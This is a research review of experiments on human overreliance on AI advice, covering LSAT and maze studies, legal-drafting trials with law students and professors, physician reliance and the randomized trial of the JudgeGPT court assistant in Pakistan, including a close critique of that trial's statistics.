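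P(advice is wrong) × P(checking reveals the error) × cost of a wrong answer > cost of checking

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a memo is wrong and an 80% chance that checking would reveal the error, and she would spend two hours to avoid a wrong ruling. Checking is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 120 minutes, or just under 10. She will spend two minutes reading the statute the memo quotes, but not an hour looking for cases it left out. If the memos improve until only 2% are wrong, checking is worth less than two minutes, and she may stop reading the statute.

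Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account by giving 731 people mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI, whose answers the researchers had written, named the right exit 80% of the time. In some conditions the maze also showed the AI's route as a highlighted line. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

The highlighted route reduced overreliance in large mazes, which took a lot of effort to solve alone, but not in small or medium ones. A written route ("left, up, right") didn't reduce it in mazes of any size, because people had to trace each word on the maze to check it. When the highlighted line changed color after crossing a wall, nobody followed the wrong answers, though only 15 people saw that version. People also followed fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

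This account fits most of the other experiments. The explanations of visual puzzles resembled the written routes, since readers had to match sentences about shapes to a picture. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of an explanation against the question. The contradiction about Brazil was easy to notice because both population figures were in the same paragraph. But readers could not confirm from Marusich and colleagues' explanations that a student would pass, however carefully they read them.

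The earlier LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues fits less well. Its explanations were also in prose and concerned the same kind of question, but they made people worse at handling wrong answers, possibly because they were only one or two sentences long and just defended an answer, while ChatGPT-5 may have set out steps that readers could test. However, when Cohen and colleagues reused the human explanations from that experiment, students recovered from slightly more errors with them than with the bare answer. The participants may therefore matter as much as the text, since Bansal and colleagues tested online workers and Cohen and colleagues tested science and engineering students.

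Vasconcelos and colleagues also expect explanations to help less when reading one takes about as much effort as answering the question, as in reading comprehension. For LSAT questions, reading the explanation could take about as much effort as answering or much less, depending on the reader and the explanation. Cohen and colleagues say that their two experiments differed in too many ways to identify the cause. The effort of checking is a good explanation for the pattern, but nobody has yet tested it by giving people legal arguments that are easy or hard to verify.

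### Warnings and highlighted words

If people don't check advice enough, software might prompt them to. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested three ways of doing this with 400 online participants and advice from GPT-4o. Each person answered two difficult LSAT questions alone, read the advice, and answered again. The advice was right about half the time.

One group saw a fixed disclaimer below the advice, telling them to verify it. A second group saw highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability. A third group read an argument that never stated which answer it supported, so they had to work it out. The figures below cover cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

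| Form of advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanation | 66% | 56% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Without a stated answer | 58% | 37% |

With the ordinary explanation, people switched to wrong advice almost as readily as to right advice. Highlighting, leaving out the answer, and adding a disclaimer each reduced switching to wrong advice. The first two also seemed to reduce switching to right advice, though those drops were not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between switching to right advice and switching to wrong advice. None of the changes significantly improved final accuracy.

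The highlighting may have failed because it marked uncertainty about which word to use rather than about whether the statement was correct. A model can give a word a low probability because several synonyms would do. It can also give a high probability to the section number of a statute that the legislature has since repealed.

Any court could add the disclaimer at little cost, but its benefit may not last or carry over to other tasks. Participants saw it on a handful of questions, while a judge would see it under every memo for years, and Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore it. It also failed to improve the balance between following good and bad advice in their second task, estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar.

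In that second task, GPT-4o's advice worked through a calculation and usually ended with a figure, so the task also shows how people respond to a number that comes with reasons. When the advice clearly differed from people's own estimates, they moved more than halfway toward the model's figure in 61% of cases and adopted it almost exactly in 33%. Few people have a firm opinion about how many jellybeans fill a jar, so judges would probably move less on bail or a sentence. But the result suggests that a memo recommending $5,000 bail could influence judges more than bare scores did in some experiments, where the adjustments were small.

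On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice about it. A judge who feels surer after reading a memo therefore shouldn't take that as evidence that the memo is right.

### Which legal questions a judge can check from the page

Some legal questions are like LSAT questions in that the judge has everything she needs to check the answer. If a memo concludes that a party filed a motion two days late, she can compare the date stamp with the rule and count the days. If it concludes that an affidavit omits something a statute requires, she can read both documents. Here a memo should help her follow good advice and catch bad advice, especially if it quotes the relevant passages. The Default Assistant suits these questions because it uses a fixed list of requirements and quotes the filings.

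Other errors are not visible in the text. A memo may describe three cases accurately but omit a fourth that overruled them. Every step the judge checks will be correct, and she will find the error only by repeating the search herself. Explanations are likely to do the most harm with errors like this, because they make the answer more convincing without making it easier to test.

Predictions are hard to check for a different reason. If a memo says that the young shoplifter will probably return to court because he has a stable address and a job, the judge can confirm the address and the job, but not that they make him likely to return, however fluent the memo is. She would learn more about this from a tested risk score, because someone has at least counted how often people with his score came back.

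Questions of judgment, such as how much a defendant's age should count in his favor, have no step that a judge could verify in the same way. Each LSAT question has one correct answer, so the success of written explanations on that test is weak evidence of how judges would handle a memo that weighs mercy against risk.

Judges also have advantages that the participants in these experiments lacked. They know the law, so they can check an argument more quickly, and in a contested case the losing side's lawyer has a strong incentive to point out a missing precedent. But a bail hearing of a few minutes leaves little time for such checks, so the same judge might check every citation in a memo about a contested appeal and none in a memo about bail.

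## Experiments with lawyers, law students and court reviewers

Legal training might protect a judge against a fluent but wrong memo, but it may not help much if good legal prose makes her assume the analysis is good too. Researchers could test this directly by giving judges or law clerks correct and incorrect memos and comparing their rulings with those of colleagues who got no memo. English-language searches of the web and of preprints in December 2026 found no such experiment.

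Some studies with judges are closely related but test something else. The experiments by Posner and Saran and *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* only compare models with judges who received no advice from them. The latter compares the sentences that three models and 123 retired judges gave in two fictional cases. Mehmood and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 1,559 Pakistani judges that varied their access to an assistant and their training, but not whether the assistant was right. The other evidence comes mostly from law students and law professors.

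### Checking debt cases against the filings

When a defendant never responds to a debt lawsuit, the company that sued can request a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so there is rarely an opposing lawyer to point out the company's mistakes. Court attorneys check as many as 30,000 of these requests a year and spend about four minutes on each. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% they found a defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over, and in 10% an inconsistency that should have reduced the amount awarded.

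They then tested the Default Assistant with 66 law students, who first had 80 minutes of training designed with a court attorney. The students reviewed real cases for up to ten minutes each and decided whether each met seven legal requirements. Half of the reviews came from students who had only the case files. The others also saw a recommendation ("Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied"), a short explanation, and the quotations or tables that supported it. They could open the original page with the cited passage highlighted. The software discarded any quotation it couldn't find in the filings, which guards against invented evidence.

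The table shows how often the students and the tool gave the right answer.

| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the company sued in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
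| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Evidence that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |

The tool raised students' average accuracy across the seven requirements from about 88% to 94% and cut the average time they spent on each requirement by 13 seconds, or 26%. The accuracy gains were statistically significant only for the requirements in the first three rows, where a reviewer has to search many pages for a particular fact. A student can confirm a highlighted payment date in seconds but might need minutes to find it, so the result fits the earlier argument about the effort of checking.

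The tool alone averaged about 93%, roughly one percentage point below the students who used their own judgment, and the difference was not statistically significant. A student who copied every recommendation would therefore have done nearly as well. The gain in accuracy is good evidence that the tool helped, but weak evidence that students could tell its good recommendations from its bad ones.

### What students did when the tool was wrong

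Worledge and colleagues also looked separately at the tool's mistakes. Students who used the tool caught most of them, but students without it tended to do slightly better on the same cases. Even if the tool failed mainly on hard questions, both groups faced the same ones, so it seems to have caused some errors that students would otherwise have avoided, although it prevented more errors than it caused.

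The overall accuracy figures limit how well the students can have done at both parts of the job. For the date of last payment, the tool was right 87% of the time and students using it were right 88% of the time, so

0.88 = 0.87 × agreement rate + 0.13 × error recovery

If students corrected half of the wrong recommendations on this requirement, they followed about 94% of the correct ones. If they corrected more, they must also have rejected more correct ones. Some of the tool's apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key, which three law student assistants decided by majority vote. Before the vote, the assistants agreed on the date of last payment 88% of the time.

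The students' tendency to object too often also affected the results. Without the tool, only 34% of their objections to the debtor's address were justified, compared with 57% with it. The court, by contrast, granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although six had a defect that should have prevented judgment. A tool that reassures suspicious students could affect court staff differently, because staff who already approve almost everything need its warnings more than its reassurance. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court, which could also show whether people check less as they get used to the tool.

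The Default Assistant falls somewhere between a risk score and a memo. It gives reasons and quotations, but each recommendation concerns one narrow question with two possible answers. A long memo can use the wrong rule or contain a faulty step between two correctly quoted cases, and students in this experiment never had to look for such errors.

### Highlighted text and short summaries

Highlighting may have helped students even if they paid little attention to the tool's conclusions. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) separated the effects of highlighting and summaries in an experiment with 206 law students. The students read legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and had to identify relevant text and judge the quality of the complaint. Some saw passages that an AI system had highlighted, some saw its one-sentence summary of the document, some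 saw both, and others had no help.

Highlighting cut the time students needed by about 30% without lowering any measure of quality. Summaries alone made no difference to speed or quality. Students who had both were faster than those with no help but slower than those who had only the highlights. Perhaps the summary gave them more to read without saving them a search. A one-sentence summary contains hardly any reasoning, though, so the result for summaries is weak evidence about the effect of a memo that argues for a conclusion.

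The experiment grew out of a smaller study by Norkute and colleagues (2021), in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. As Nielsen and colleagues describe it, one kind of highlighting marked the words the model weighted most heavily. It cut the checking time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint, and the employees said it made them trust the summaries more. Another kind marked words that appeared in both the summary and the complaint, and didn't save time. Greater trust is useful only if the summaries are good. To test whether highlights also help people reject bad summaries, researchers would have to include some and count how many people accept them.

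No participant in either experiment was asked to rule on a motion. The experiments are still relevant to courts because highlights direct a judge to the evidence without telling her what to conclude. Highlights can mislead her only by leaving something unmarked, such as the paragraph that defeats the claim.

### Legal drafting with a model

Other trials have measured the quality of written work. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, gave students law school exams with and without GPT-4. GPT-4 helped them on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays, and its effect depended heavily on the student's initial skill. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The graders didn't know who had used it. Students with GPT-4 worked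 much faster, but their work improved only slightly and unevenly.

The next trial found clearer gains with newer tools. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested Vincent AI, a legal research tool that uses retrieval-augmented generation, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that generated a chain of thought before answering. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), both tools improved the quality of work by 127 students at two law schools on four of six assignments. Productivity rose on five of the six, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. OpenAI and Vincent's owner, vLex, provided free access but didn't fund the trial.

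Work can score higher on overall quality without being more accurate. AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, the trial's registration, defines overall quality as an average of the scores from 1 to 7 that law professors would give for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism. If organization, clarity and professionalism each rose by one point while accuracy fell by one, with analysis unchanged, the average would rise by 0.4. Similarly, a model could make a court's rulings easier to read but less accurate. In the trial itself, o1-preview improved the depth of the students' analysis as well as the presentation of their work.

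The researchers also counted hallucinations, which are things a model makes up, such as a case that doesn't exist. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* reports 11 in the work that students did with o1-preview. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan's law magazine, each student did two assignments with each tool and two without AI. If every student finished, they did 254 assignments with o1-preview, and there was about one hallucination for every 23 assignments. Some of the 11 may have been made-up facts rather than invented citations.

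The students handed in this work, so they had either missed the hallucinations or left them in, despite their training. The count of 11 includes only the hallucinations that remained, so researchers would also need to know how many the students noticed and removed to calculate error recovery. Work done with Vincent contained no more hallucinations than work done without AI. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude only that Vincent avoids adding hallucinations, but vLex describes it as hallucinating less than human researchers.

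Warnings and training may not be enough to keep people checking a model's output. LSJ's *The Sirens Song of GenAI* describes students who failed to verify output even after training and feedback on responsible use. Its author suggests that people start out cautious but become overconfident as they read more authoritative, mostly accurate text. He calls this "verification drift". The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require repeatedly measuring how often the same people check.

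### A model can help people understand the law and still spoil their drafts

Four law professors at the University of Minnesota worried that lawyers who let a model read the sources for them would understand the law less well. They tested this with about 100 upper-level law students. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the four, explains the design in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* First, the students read a fixed set of legal materials and synthesized the rules in writing, half of them using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Then, without AI, everyone answered multiple-choice questions and wrote a memo applying the rules to a new problem. Finally, everyone used AI to revise the memo.

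Students who used Gemini at the start wrote better memos once they could no longer use it, although the professors had predicted they would do worse. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports a 50% to 70% improvement in their syntheses. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the synthesis, the advantage in the later memo disappeared, which suggests that Gemini helped by improving students' understanding of the rules. However, the researchers had told the students to read the sources, check Gemini's output against them, and ask follow-up questions, so a judge who skips these steps may not learn as much.

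In the revision stage, students with weak memos tended to improve them with AI, but students with strong memos often made theirs worse. Schwarcz speculates that the strong writers were tired after nearly three hours, had only about 20 minutes left, and accepted changes that made precise sentences vaguer.

Part of the pattern could also come from chance in the grading. An unusually high grade is often partly luck, so the memo's next grade will tend to be lower even if the memo hasn't changed, and unusually low grades will tend to rise for the same reason. Everyone used AI in the final stage, so there was no group revising without it that could be used to estimate the size of this effect.

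If the decline is real, judges who write a good ruling themselves and then ask a model to polish it may make it worse. Forming an independent view first may protect a judge from adopting a model's conclusion, but it doesn't prevent the model from changing the meaning of a sentence. Replacing "must" with "should" in a ruling could cause another lawsuit.

### Law professors' preferences

Even very experienced lawyers often think that models write good legal answers. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 contract law professors from 14 American law schools. The professors wrote questions that students might ask during office hours, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor then answered ten questions that someone else had written. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the professors' casebook, answered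 the same questions.

The professors made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of anonymous answers, choosing the one they would rather give a student. They preferred a model's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time, and all 16 professors chose the models' answers more often than their colleagues'. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues'.

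The models had some advantages over the professors that they might not have over a careful judge or clerk. The professors were supposed to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to do no research. Most answers were only about 50 to 110 words long. Longer answers won more often, but differences in length and style accounted for only part of the models' lead. The professors agreed with one another more than a shared liking for model answers would explain, so they were probably responding to the content as well as the polish.

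This is strong evidence that experts find model-written legal prose good, but not that the prose changes their decisions or misleads them. The professors didn't answer the same question before and after reading a model's analysis, and they could prefer an answer as teaching while disagreeing with its conclusion. Many of the questions also had no single right answer. The harm flags recorded only the problems that professors noticed, so a convincing answer with an error that none of them spotted would count as harmless.

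Salinas and colleagues also checked whether professors who wrote the best answers were more likely to notice flaws in the models' answers, which bears on whether expertise protects people from being misled. They found no clear difference between stronger and weaker professors. This may be because the answers had few serious flaws, since the researchers didn't plant any.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports on language models that attempted the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts. Their written judgments scored very well for style and language. At first glance, even the exam jury thought the judgments were legally valid, but it found serious weaknesses when it graded them. The jury's training helped because its members had the job of looking for faults and the time to do it. A judge with a full docket may have time only for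 a first glance. The paper reports the jury's first impression as an observation and gives no count of how many flawed judgments would have fooled its members.

### Physicians given right and wrong advice

Physicians resemble judges more closely than online volunteers do, since they have long training and usually decide under time pressure. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 736 answers that physicians gave to medical cases on their own with the answers they gave to the same cases when they had a model's advice. Physicians who had been wrong switched to the right answer 64% of the time when the model was right. However, those who had been right gave up their correct answer 35% of the time when the model was wrong.

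Unlike the agreement rate and error recovery, these two rates exclude cases in which the physician and the model already agreed.

Physicians followed advice much more often when a citation supported it, whether the advice was right or wrong. They switched to correct advice 77% of the time when it had a supporting citation and 34% when it had none. When the advice was wrong, they kept their own right answer 35% of the time if the advice had a supporting citation and 92% if it had none. A physician judged whether a citation supported the advice, and the researchers couldn't assign this at random. Other differences between the cases may therefore explain part of the gap.

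The mostly accurate source links in the earlier quiz experiment made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but a citation that appears to support a wrong answer can make them more likely to accept it. In a legal memo, such a citation might be a real precedent that is quoted accurately but applied to facts it doesn't cover. A judge who confirms that the case exists and contains the quotation could become more confident in a wrong conclusion.

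### The missing combination

To measure whether written analysis misleads legal professionals, an experiment needs a known right answer, advice that the researchers made correct in some cases and wrong in others, and participants who make a decision. None of the experiments with legally trained people has all three.

| Experiment | Known right answer? | Did researchers vary whether the advice was right? | What participants did |
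|---|---|---|---|
| Worledge and colleagues | Yes, from trained reviewers | No, but the tool made some mistakes of its own | Decided whether cases met legal requirements |
| Nielsen and colleagues | In part, through measures of quality | No, they varied its form | Found passages and judged complaints |
| Choi and Schwarcz | For multiple-choice questions | No | Took law exams |
| Choi and colleagues | No, graders scored the work | No | Did legal writing tasks |
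| Schwarcz and colleagues | In part, through grading rubrics | No, they varied the tool | Did legal writing tasks |
| Minnesota trial, described by Minnesota Law | For multiple-choice questions | No | Wrote and revised a memo |
| Salinas and colleagues | For some questions | No | Chose the answer they preferred |

The default judgment experiment comes closest, because its participants made decisions that researchers could mark as right or wrong, and they sometimes received wrong advice. But they were students in a simulation, and the errors were GPT-4.1's own mistakes, not ones the researchers chose. Choosing the errors lets researchers compare those that are easy to catch, such as citing invented cases, with those that are harder to catch, such as citing overruled ones.

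It is also unclear how much the law students' training protected them from bad advice. They caught most of the Default Assistant's mistakes, but they also had the filings and could check quotations. The students Cohen and colleagues tested on LSAT questions had no legal training, yet those who read the model's explanations corrected nearly half of its wrong answers. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to show the same correct and incorrect advice to people with and without legal training.

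Researchers have already planted errors in legal material to test models, so the method is practical. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models acted as judges and received a lawyer's submission that contained a planted legal error. They also had access to the correct record. The models adopted the error in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%. This rate can't be used as an estimate for human judges, and a model may sometimes have avoided the error because it remembered the case from its training.

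In the experiment, the models usually avoided the error without mentioning it, and explicitly corrected it in only 9% of rulings. When the instructions stated the judge's obligation to deal with such errors, the models corrected it in 25% of rulings, but still adopted it about as often as before. A trial with human judges would also need to record both silent avoidance and explicit correction. Judges could reject a bad argument without saying so, and a researcher who read only their written reasons would then miss many of the errors they had caught.

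## The randomized trial of an AI assistant in Pakistan's courts

In 2024, Pakistan had 2.26 million pending court cases, most of them in the trial courts, and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, while the European Union has 22. Mehmood and colleagues worked with the country's Federal Judicial Academy, which trains judges, to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot for the trial courts. They then ran a randomized trial with 1,559 volunteers, about half of the country's trial judges, and offered the tool to 1,377 of them for use in real cases. They mainly wanted to know whether such a tool makes courts more productive, so the trial provides much less evidence about whether the tool changes what judges decide.

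### How JudgeGPT answers a question

JudgeGPT combines OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models with a library of 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes. The developers cut the documents into passages of about 1,000 tokens. For each question, the software gives the model the ten passages whose words best match it. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only cases from the material it receives. Footnotes link to the passages so the judge can read the rulings.

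The search works on keywords, so it favors rulings that use the same words as the request. One judge asked for rulings on cases where the location of a property is disputed. The search could miss a controlling ruling that refers to "boundaries" instead, and the judge would not be able to tell from the footnotes that it was missing.

Mehmood and colleagues don't report how often the answers were wrong or how often judges opened the footnotes. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a repost of an article from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, also notes that hallucination rates are missing. It quotes a judge who used to read ten pages of a precedent and now asks JudgeGPT for a summary, which takes seconds. A judge who works like this saves a lot of time but may not notice if the summary is wrong.

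According to the Pakistani policy institute IPRI (2025), the country's Supreme Court ruled in March 2025 that AI may support judges but not replace them. Nukta's *Use of AI in courts* describes a ruling that lists automation bias and unfair influence on decisions among the risks of AI and urges judges to "trust-but-verify".

### Three arms and two lotteries

The trial had three arms. In the largest, 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and targeted training. The training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on using the tool for research, summaries and drafting, and on checking its output. Another 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a generic course on law and technology. The control group of 182 judges took the generic course but did not receive JudgeGPT.

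The paper presents this as a single random assignment, but an October 2024 design document by Mehmood and colleagues describes two lotteries. The second was needed because hundreds more judges asked to join after hearing about the tool.

| Group | Judges | Lottery | Course began | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 487 | February 2024 | March 2024 | JudgeGPT and targeted training |
| 2 | 492 | February 2024 | September 2024 | JudgeGPT and targeted training |
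| 3A | 218 | October 2024 | February 2025 | JudgeGPT and targeted training |
| 3B | 180 | October 2024 | February 2025 | JudgeGPT and generic course |
| 3C | 182 | October 2024 | February 2025 | Generic course only |

Of the judges who received targeted training, only Group 3A entered the same lottery as those who took the generic course. The other 979 had volunteered earlier and differed somewhat from the later volunteers. They rated their workload at 6.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 to 6.2 in the later groups, and their confidence in legal research at about 6.7, compared with 6.2. Comparisons between the full arms therefore mix the effect of the training with differences between early and later volunteers.

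Mehmood and colleagues also separately compared each group that had targeted training with the controls, and they describe the results as broadly similar but less precise. That description is generous for one outcome, the share of judges who said they used generative AI at work at least once or twice a week. Targeted training raised this share by 13 percentage points across the full arms, by 21 points in Group 1, and by only 8 points in Group 3A, where the increase could be due to chance.

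### How much judges used it

Judges with targeted training sent about 212 more prompts than the control group, which had no access, while judges with the generic course sent about 25 more. The early groups' extra time with the tool doesn't explain the gap. Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, and the others fewer than 50. Some of the difference came from five assignments in the targeted course that required AI.

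Use declined over time in both arms. In March 2024, 376 of 499 registered users logged in and sent an average of 76 prompts. In August, 206 of 507 did. New groups then brought the number of active users up to 692, but in May 2026 only 234 of 1,531 registered users were active, and they sent an average of 14 prompts. This resembles the declining influence of risk scores in Virginia and Kentucky. Saving judges some writing evidently wasn't enough to keep most of them using the tool.

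However, they may have switched to other chatbots. In the control group, which never had JudgeGPT, 55% of judges said they used generative AI at work at least once or twice a week. AI-detection software classified 15% of the text in the control group's opinions as AI-generated. The trial therefore compares a specialized assistant with whatever chatbots judges found for themselves, and probably understates the difference between using AI and not using it.

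### What judges asked for

Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to classify the conversations by what the judge seemed to want. They gave it the judges' prompts but not JudgeGPT's replies.

In nearly 60% of prompts, judges sought information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, they asked JudgeGPT to help carry out a decision they had already made, for example by drafting an order or correcting its grammar. In another fifth, they gave it substantive work, such as assessing what the right decision was, producing the reasoning or writing an opinion with little input from the judge. One judge asked whether a man accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. Another described a dispute between two brothers over their father's business and asked how the case should end.

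Direct requests for a decision were less common than the last category suggests. They made up 8% of conversations for the average judge but less than 1% for half of the judges, so a minority of judges must have made most of them.

Even the answer to a request for information can determine a ruling. One judge asked whether a plaintiff has to appear in person when filing a family suit. If JudgeGPT wrongly answered yes, the judge might reject a valid suit without having asked how to rule. However, a judge who asks whether to grant bail may already have a view and may ignore the answer. The categories show where JudgeGPT could have influenced judges, but not whether it did.

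One judge, who had already reached a conclusion, told JudgeGPT to rewrite an order in light of a particular precedent and to stress that the court could not hear the suit. The rewritten order may read like careful reasoning even if nobody asked whether the precedent applied.

Compared with the generic course, targeted training led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving and summarizing text and less for open legal questions, which the training had warned them about. Telkom University reports that the training also lowered the proportion of inappropriate delegation. But judges with targeted training sent about eight times as many prompts, so they probably delegated more substantive work in total.

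### Whether courts resolved more cases

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore gave each district an exposure:

exposure = judges given JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024 / all active judges in 2023

They then compared how the number of resolved cases changed in 2024 in districts with high and low exposure. They estimate that raising exposure from 0 to 1 would add 9,239 cases a year. At the median exposure of about 0.20, this comes to 1,848 cases, or 6.3% of the 29,201 that an average district resolves. David Autor, an economist at MIT, told IEEE Spectrum that he found the increase credible.

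The district estimate warrants less confidence because a lottery decided which volunteers got access first, but not how many judges volunteered in each district. Suppose two districts have 20 judges each. In one, eight volunteer and four of them win access, so exposure is 0.20. In the other, nobody volunteers and exposure is 0. This difference in exposure comes entirely from volunteering. If a reform-minded senior judge encouraged judges to sign up and pushed them to clear old cases, the estimate would mix the effect of that push with any effect of JudgeGPT. Comparing districts with the same share of volunteers would largely solve this problem, but Mehmood and colleagues don't adjust for the number of volunteers.

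Group 2's early access adds to the problem. An April 2024 plan by Mehmood and colleagues had these 492 judges waiting until November, but they got access in September. Districts with many volunteers tended to have more judges in both groups, but exposure counts only those in Group 1. If Group 2 resolved cases faster from September to December, Group 1's effect could therefore look larger.

The national figures also change a lot from year to year. Trial courts closed 3.7 million cases in 2021, 1.8 million in 2022, 3.3 million in 2023 and 5.0 million in 2024. Even if the estimate is right, Group 1 would account for only about 14% of the rise in 2024. Something else caused most of the rise, and its effect may have been stronger in the districts where more judges volunteered.

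A more basic problem is visible in the paper's summary statistics. Exposure is a share, so it can't exceed 1, and it should average around 0.2 because Group 1 made up 487 of roughly 2,400 sitting judges. The summary table instead gives a mean of 1.68, a standard deviation of 4.9 and a maximum of 48. This could be a mistake in that table alone, since the main text gives the standard deviation as 0.20. But the reported standard errors suggest that the impossible values were also in the main analysis. With one year of data after the training and three before it, a rough formula is

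standard error ≈ unexplained variation / (standard deviation of exposure × √(0.75 × number of districts))

The unexplained variation is about 17,000 cases, and there are 118 districts. The standard error should therefore be around 9,000 if the standard deviation of exposure were 0.20, and around 400 if it were 4.9. The reported standard error is 600. For appeals, the same calculation gives about 8 with the smaller standard deviation and 0.3 with the larger, and the reported standard error is 0.48. The formula treats all districts as equally variable, which they aren't, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of about 15 for both outcomes to fit the smaller standard deviation. If the impossible values were in the analysis, a few districts could have produced most of the estimate, and the 6.3% figure would not describe a typical district.

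The estimated effect also seems large for how little judges used the tool. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that each trained judge resolved 38.5 more cases a month, on top of a usual 115. From March to August 2024, when only Group 1 had access, registered users averaged about ten conversations a month. To account for the effect, each conversation would have had to lead to nearly four more resolved cases. That is a lot to expect, although a judge who saves an afternoon on one long judgment might resolve several simple cases, and the training may have helped in other ways.

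### The researchers' checks

Mehmood and colleagues checked the result in many ways. Before 2024, trends in high-exposure and low-exposure districts differed little. The estimate stayed positive when they left out any one region. It also held up in a bootstrap test and after corrections for testing several outcomes. When they reshuffled treatment 1,000 times, the real estimate was far larger than the estimates from the reshuffled data. Judges with JudgeGPT didn't report longer hours or heavier workloads, so the increase doesn't seem to come from their working harder.

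The similar earlier trends are the best answer to the objection about volunteers, because they make a lasting difference between keen and reluctant districts less likely. They can't rule out a reform that began in 2024. The reshuffling would help with this only if it reassigned access among the volunteers, keeping each district's number of volunteers the same, and the paper doesn't specify whether it did. In a further test, exposure was unrelated to district characteristics in 2023, but the test compared each district with its own average over several years, so it doesn't show that high-exposure and low-exposure districts were alike.

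An alternative analysis avoids the impossible shares by using the logarithm of the number of trained judges, and it also finds a positive effect, although the version with the most controls is significant only at the 10% level. But the effect is too large to be credible. It implies that a district going from five trained judges to ten would resolve about 15,000 more cases a year, or 3,000 for each additional trained judge, while a judge normally decides about 1,400. More likely, large districts had more trained judges and also gained more cases when the national total rose by half. The analysis adjusts for the number of judges, but this evidently doesn't fully account for differences in district size.

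The trial's registered plan did not list the number of resolved cases as a primary outcome, although its introduction mentioned faster case disposal as an aim. Mehmood and colleagues explain that the court records weren't available when they registered the trial. JudgeGPT may well have helped courts resolve more cases, but the evidence for the 6.3% increase is much weaker than its small standard error suggests. The paper's estimate that each dollar spent on running JudgeGPT saves $38.50 depends on that increase and on the assumption that courts would employ fewer judges.

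### Why fewer appeals may not mean better rulings

More losing parties might have appealed if judges had resolved cases faster by deciding them carelessly. Mehmood and colleagues found that appeals per 1,000 resolved cases were flat or slightly lower in districts with more exposure. At the median exposure, the rate fell by less than 0.2 from an average of 19.4. They describe this result as suggestive because it isn't statistically significant under their strictest corrections.

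The mix of cases could explain the fall in the appeal rate. In the district data, there are about 38 appeals per 1,000 resolved civil cases but only 0.6 per 1,000 resolved criminal cases. Criminal cases also accounted for most of the national increase in 2024 and about 85% of the additional cases in the alternative analysis. A larger share of criminal cases lowers the overall appeal rate even if no ruling improves.

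For example, a district that resolves 12,000 civil and 17,000 criminal cases would have about 16.1 appeals per 1,000 cases. If it resolved another 1,848 criminal cases, its rate would drop to about 15.2. This is a larger fall than the one Mehmood and colleagues found, and their main estimate doesn't adjust for the mix of civil and criminal cases, so appeals in civil cases could even have risen.

Appeals are also a weak test of whether rulings are correct, because a poor litigant may accept a wrong ruling and a rich one may appeal a correct ruling to gain time. Reversals would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues expect it to take several years for enough appeals to reach the higher courts.

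### How a model graded the opinions

Mehmood and colleagues also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had written before or after the training. They used GPT-5-mini to compare an earlier opinion with a later one by the same judge on clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning. The model rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of pairs from judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training, compared with 42% of pairs from the control group.

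Two Pakistani lawyers checked GPT-5-mini's grading of 90 pairs of opinions without knowing which opinion in each pair came first. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%). When both lawyers preferred the same opinion, the model's choice matched theirs in 75.9% of cases. Guessing would produce 50% agreement.

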